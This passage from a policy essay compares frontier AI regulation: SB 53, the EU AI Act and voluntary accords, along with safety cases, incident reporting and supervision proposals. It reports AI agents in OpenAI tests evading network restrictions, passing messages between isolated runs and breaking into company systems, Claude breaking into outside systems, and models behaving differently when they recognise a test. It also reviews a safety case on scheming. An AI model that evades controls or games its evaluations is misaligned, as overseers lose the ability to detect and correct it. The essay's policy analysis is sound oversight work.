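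California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

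| | Main promise or duty | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing agreements | Early access to major models | Government testers | No fine, and no power to block a release |
| June 2026 US framework | Access up to 30 days before trusted partners | The NSA and other agencies | No penalty in the order, but the government has used export controls |
| White House accord | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and board oversight | An auditor the company hires | No stated penalty |
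| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal from the market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |

The EU's penalties are far heavier than California's. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation would equal less than half an hour of that company's revenue.

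A general law also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, a detailed voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but the Act still applies to it. By contrast, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, so its deadlines don't apply to them.

Both laws still leave companies a lot of freedom. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so a company can comply by keeping modest promises. But the state can punish a company for breaking those promises, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the accord goes further in that respect.

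SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't name private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so a safety researcher who takes a concern to one of them may have less protection than one who takes it to the government.

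## Would this kind of agreement work for frontier AI models?

Utah can learn from Doctronic's pilot because the AI does one job and a physician sees each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. People use a frontier model for thousands of tasks, and its developer never meets them. The table compares six conditions that made the earlier agreements testable and adds a column for narrow products that companies build on frontier models.

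| Condition | Earlier example | Frontier model | Narrow product built on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Doctronic's AI may renew 191 listed drugs | Absent: one model writes code, gives medical advice and operates computers | Good |
| Countable outcomes | Physicians record how often they disagree with the AI | Partial: testers can count common errors but not disasters | Partial: rare injuries are still hard to count |
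| Quick feedback | A physician checks each renewal before issue | Partial: companies fix some flaws within a day and miss others for months | Good while an expert checks each output |
| Reversible harm | A company in the UK sandbox refunds lost money | Partial for a model on the developer's servers, absent for one people can download | Partial: a refund is possible, but an injury may be permanent |
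| Rule already in force | Licensing law stops software from prescribing | Partial: some laws impose safety duties, but US law requires no approval before release | Good in fields such as medicine and finance |
| Regulator able to stop the product | Utah can cancel an agreement at any time | Partial: governments have some power over hosted models, little over downloaded copies | Good |

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how the model was released. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 because customers reached it through the company's service. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Switching off a hosted model also doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it.

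Feedback can also be slow because people may notice a problem without understanding it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Government testers with a few weeks' access would probably have found the problem even harder to spot than OpenAI's own staff, who were running the tests.

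### Why a clean record says almost nothing

The worst mismatch is in counting outcomes. Suppose each release of a frontier model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Ten releases would then pass without one about 99 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990). But ten releases would also usually pass safely if the risk were ten times higher:

| Chance of disaster per release | Chance that ten releases pass without one | Chance of at least one in 500 releases |
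|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99% |

Someone who initially considered failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 releases equally likely would, after ten safe releases, give the lower rate a probability of only 52 percent. Yet over 500 releases, the lower rate would produce an average of 0.5 failures, compared with 5 at the higher rate.

Ruling out a disaster rate above 1 in 1,000 releases would take about 3,000 releases without a disaster, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. Collecting that data would be intolerable, because if the rate were 1 in 1,000, 3,000 releases would cause three disasters on average.

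These figures hold only if every release is equally risky, but newer models can do more than older ones. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and doubled with each release, the first ten releases would all pass safely about 90 percent of the time, and the eleventh would carry a risk of about 1 in 10.

Counting errors works for common harms. A popular model handles so many conversations that, if somebody checks the answers, its developer could measure how often it gives bad medical advice far more precisely than Utah can measure errors in prescription renewals. Rare and very large harms are harder to measure this way, and they are a major reason governments negotiate with frontier developers.

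Aircraft engineers face the same difficulty. They aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes as a target for a safety argument rather than a measured rate. Demonstrating that rate by counting failures would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic one.

### Safety cases

Instead of counting, engineers can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for ways any of the claims could be false.

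Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both exceptional skill at hiding its actions and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found problems with both steps. They questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. The harm depended on access to a system that could change millions of machines at once. The reviewers also thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model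 performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a safety case clear enough to criticize, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. But they couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment. A regulator that accepts safety cases should require the company to say which decision each one supports.

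Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. When engineers argue that an airplane engine is safe, they can point to design decisions that made failure less likely as well as to test results. AI developers tend to write the argument after the model is finished, which risks "paper safety", where the document is only used to justify a decision the company has already made.

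Even a developer that started earlier would have trouble making a traditional safety case, which relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes modern AI as lacking all three. For example, a customer can connect a frontier model to tools that its developer never considered.

### Tests, incident reports and security checks

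Much of the evidence for a frontier safety case comes from tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The model could do worse than anything testers find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that established methods can't provide high confidence about the worst case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them.

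These tests are therefore better at flagging possible danger than at showing that a model is safe. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution because they couldn't rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a danger threshold. An agreement could make that response compulsory, so that uncertainty about a dangerous ability counts against release.

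Incident reports can reveal what the tests missed, but only if the law covers the right events. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model when it causes death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody can still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could dispute each of these conditions for an incident like OpenAI's. The EU's definition covers actual harm but not near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

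When disasters are rare, near misses are especially valuable because they happen much more often. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. A company that relies entirely on software to detect problems could miss many of them.

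Some policy experts want the government to be able to check on AI companies itself. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that the companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reports and government power to investigate serious incidents.

Security checks examine whether thieves could steal a model and whether a model could escape from a test. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. If each case appeared in a single record, a random 1 percent sample would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. Spot checks worked well for common violations in Gujarat but would probably have missed these rare break-ins.

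An outside checker can also examine only the systems it knows about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently determine which models a company uses internally or how it uses them.

Combining all four methods helps as long as they fail for different reasons. If each missed 20 percent of dangerous models independently, together they would miss about 1 in 600. But a safety case usually depends on the ability tests, so a dangerous model that the tests miss would probably get past the safety case too.

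### The case for agreements with frontier developers

The best argument for company-by-company terms is that nobody yet knows what the general rules should be. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes oversight similar to bank supervision. Officials would read internal documents, interview staff and decide what to demand based on what they found. They could begin with informal advice and delay a release if the danger became serious.

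Wills thinks negotiated agreements suit frontier AI because the technology changes too quickly for rigid rules and because companies have more expertise than the government. Officials would learn by working closely with developers, and could spread one company's good practices to the others. They could also revise their demands for each new model without waiting for a new law.

Such close attention is feasible because there are few frontier developers. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, argues that periodic inspections and standard reports aren't enough, and that officials need to develop expertise in each company. That would be far too expensive for thousands of companies, but only six signed the White House accord, so a regulator with a staff of 60 could assign ten specialists to each.

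Other proposals would put the expertise outside the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that specialized private bodies would know more about developers than an ordinary agency and could adapt better to the differences among them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release. If the developers paid for that body and chose its leaders, it would need protection from the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

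Wills accepts that supervisors could make arbitrary decisions, attract hackers looking for companies' secrets, or become too deferential to companies that pay much higher salaries. He thinks careful design can keep these risks manageable. However, his proposal depends on a law that would ban developers from activities such as training very large models unless they submit to supervision. In the bargaining model, this is a ban already in force, which gives the regulator something valuable to offer. His argument therefore supports agreements backed by such a law much more than voluntary pledges like the White House accord.

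### The case against

The threat of government action behind the present voluntary agreements is weak or unpredictable. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) quotes safety advocates who point out that the White House accord's "morally binding" promises aren't the same as enforceable ones. According to Just Security, the administration would need statutory authority to require approval before a model is released, and courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without it.

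Supporters of voluntary agreements think other pressures can work. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step toward self-regulation, though it leaves some questions open. The proposal for private governance bodies also relies on reputation. Developers that want to sell to banks and hospitals might value a trusted certificate more than they fear an ordinary fine. That is plausible for failures customers would notice, but reputation is a weaker incentive when a company can hide them.

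Competition makes expensive safeguards harder to accept. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each developer can slow its own work but not its rivals', so a company that pauses alone may lose its position without making the world safer. Countries face the same problem. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that US limits on releases could help Chinese competitors. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes that companies in the EU could look for the country with the least demanding sandbox.

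Rosenbacke and colleagues still think a developer could start by publishing the name of the person who can stop a release, how long it takes to build a model, and how long it takes to check it. This would reveal little that a competitor could exploit. Publishing the name wouldn't prevent a disaster, but it could show whether anyone has the authority to do so. The researchers also point out that rivals have accepted inspections before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites under a 1987 agreement.

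Secrecy makes it easier for developers to present themselves favorably. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares them to banks, which tend to game the stress tests regulators use to judge whether a bank could survive a crisis. California and New York partly address this by requiring large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials learn more from these summaries, but the developers still write them.

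Models can also change faster than the agreement. A frontier developer under competitive pressure might leave an agreement to avoid a slow review, as Upstart did. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) partly answer this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which proposes that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A company's duties would then continue when it replaced a model, but somebody would still have to review the new model.

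The last objection is that frontier AI can harm people who never agreed to take part. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which gives developers too little reason to prevent them. Doctronic's patients know they are using an AI, and the FCA can require a company to refund its customers. But a hospital attacked by a criminal using a frontier model is neither a party to the agreement nor a customer of the developer.

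Wills replies that supervisors would bring the public interest into decisions that companies now make alone. That would help, but an official who represents everyone can still neglect people who don't know they are at risk. Insurance that covers harm to outsiders would give the developer a financial reason to protect them, though a victim might struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

### Which terms could carry over

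Inference from small pilots doesn't carry over to rare disasters, but several of the terms regulators used in those pilots might.

A staged release limits how many people a faulty model can reach and gives defenders time to prepare. These benefits don't depend on learning how often the model would cause a disaster. A month without incidents among a few trusted partners reveals little about that rate, so it is a poor argument for releasing the model to everyone. Staged release works only while the developer can withdraw the model, so publishing the weights should come last, if at all.

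Numeric stopping rules could work for frontier AI models if they use test results instead of counts of disasters. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own safety frameworks, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, usually lack explicit numerical limits on risk. An agreement could, for example, postpone a release if outside experts found a general way around the model's biological safeguards in under 20 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute has already measured how long it takes to find such workarounds. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the government benchmark in the June executive order as a foundation for mandatory rules of this kind.

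The limit would be partly arbitrary, but agreeing on it before the results arrive makes it harder for either side to excuse a bad result. A developer might also train its model to pass the test without making it much safer. To counter this, testers could keep some of their methods secret and change them between models.

Independent checkers are also affordable. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review one safety case, so reviewing six a year would occupy two people full time. Speed is a bigger problem, because finishing one review within the June framework's 30-day window would take at least four people, even if they could divide the work perfectly. They would need to start before the developer finished the model, which would also help them examine the design decisions that Feakins and colleagues consider essential.

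Agreements would have to expire much sooner than in Utah. New York's disclosure statements for frontier developers last two years, which may suit a register of companies but is far too long for a judgment about one model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers justify how long each safety case remains valid and state which behavior would invalidate it. An agreement could expire after, say, six months, or earlier if the model gained a major new ability or access to more powerful tools.

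### Narrow products built on frontier models

Utah's method has a better chance of working for a narrow product that runs on a frontier model, such as a prescription assistant. The regulator can restrict the assistant to certain drugs, have physicians check its decisions and stop the service, even though the underlying model can also write malware. The agreement would cover the assistant's ordinary mistakes, and the government would address the model's wider dangers separately with its developer.

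The two can't be separated completely, because the developer may update the model without the assistant's maker understanding what has changed. Physicians' checks of the old version would then be weak evidence of how the new one performs. The agreement should name the exact version, require notice of changes, and require the supervised phase to be repeated if a new version fails an agreed set of tests.

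Products that share a model are also more likely to fail together. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every product that depends on it. Suppose 20 medical products each have a 5 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year. If their faults are independent, regulators can expect about one failure a year. If all the faults come from the same model, there will usually be no failures, but about one year in 20 all the products will fail at once. Twenty pilots without a serious fault would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. State regulators could address this by telling each other which underlying model each product uses and agreeing in advance who will warn the others when one of them finds a fault.
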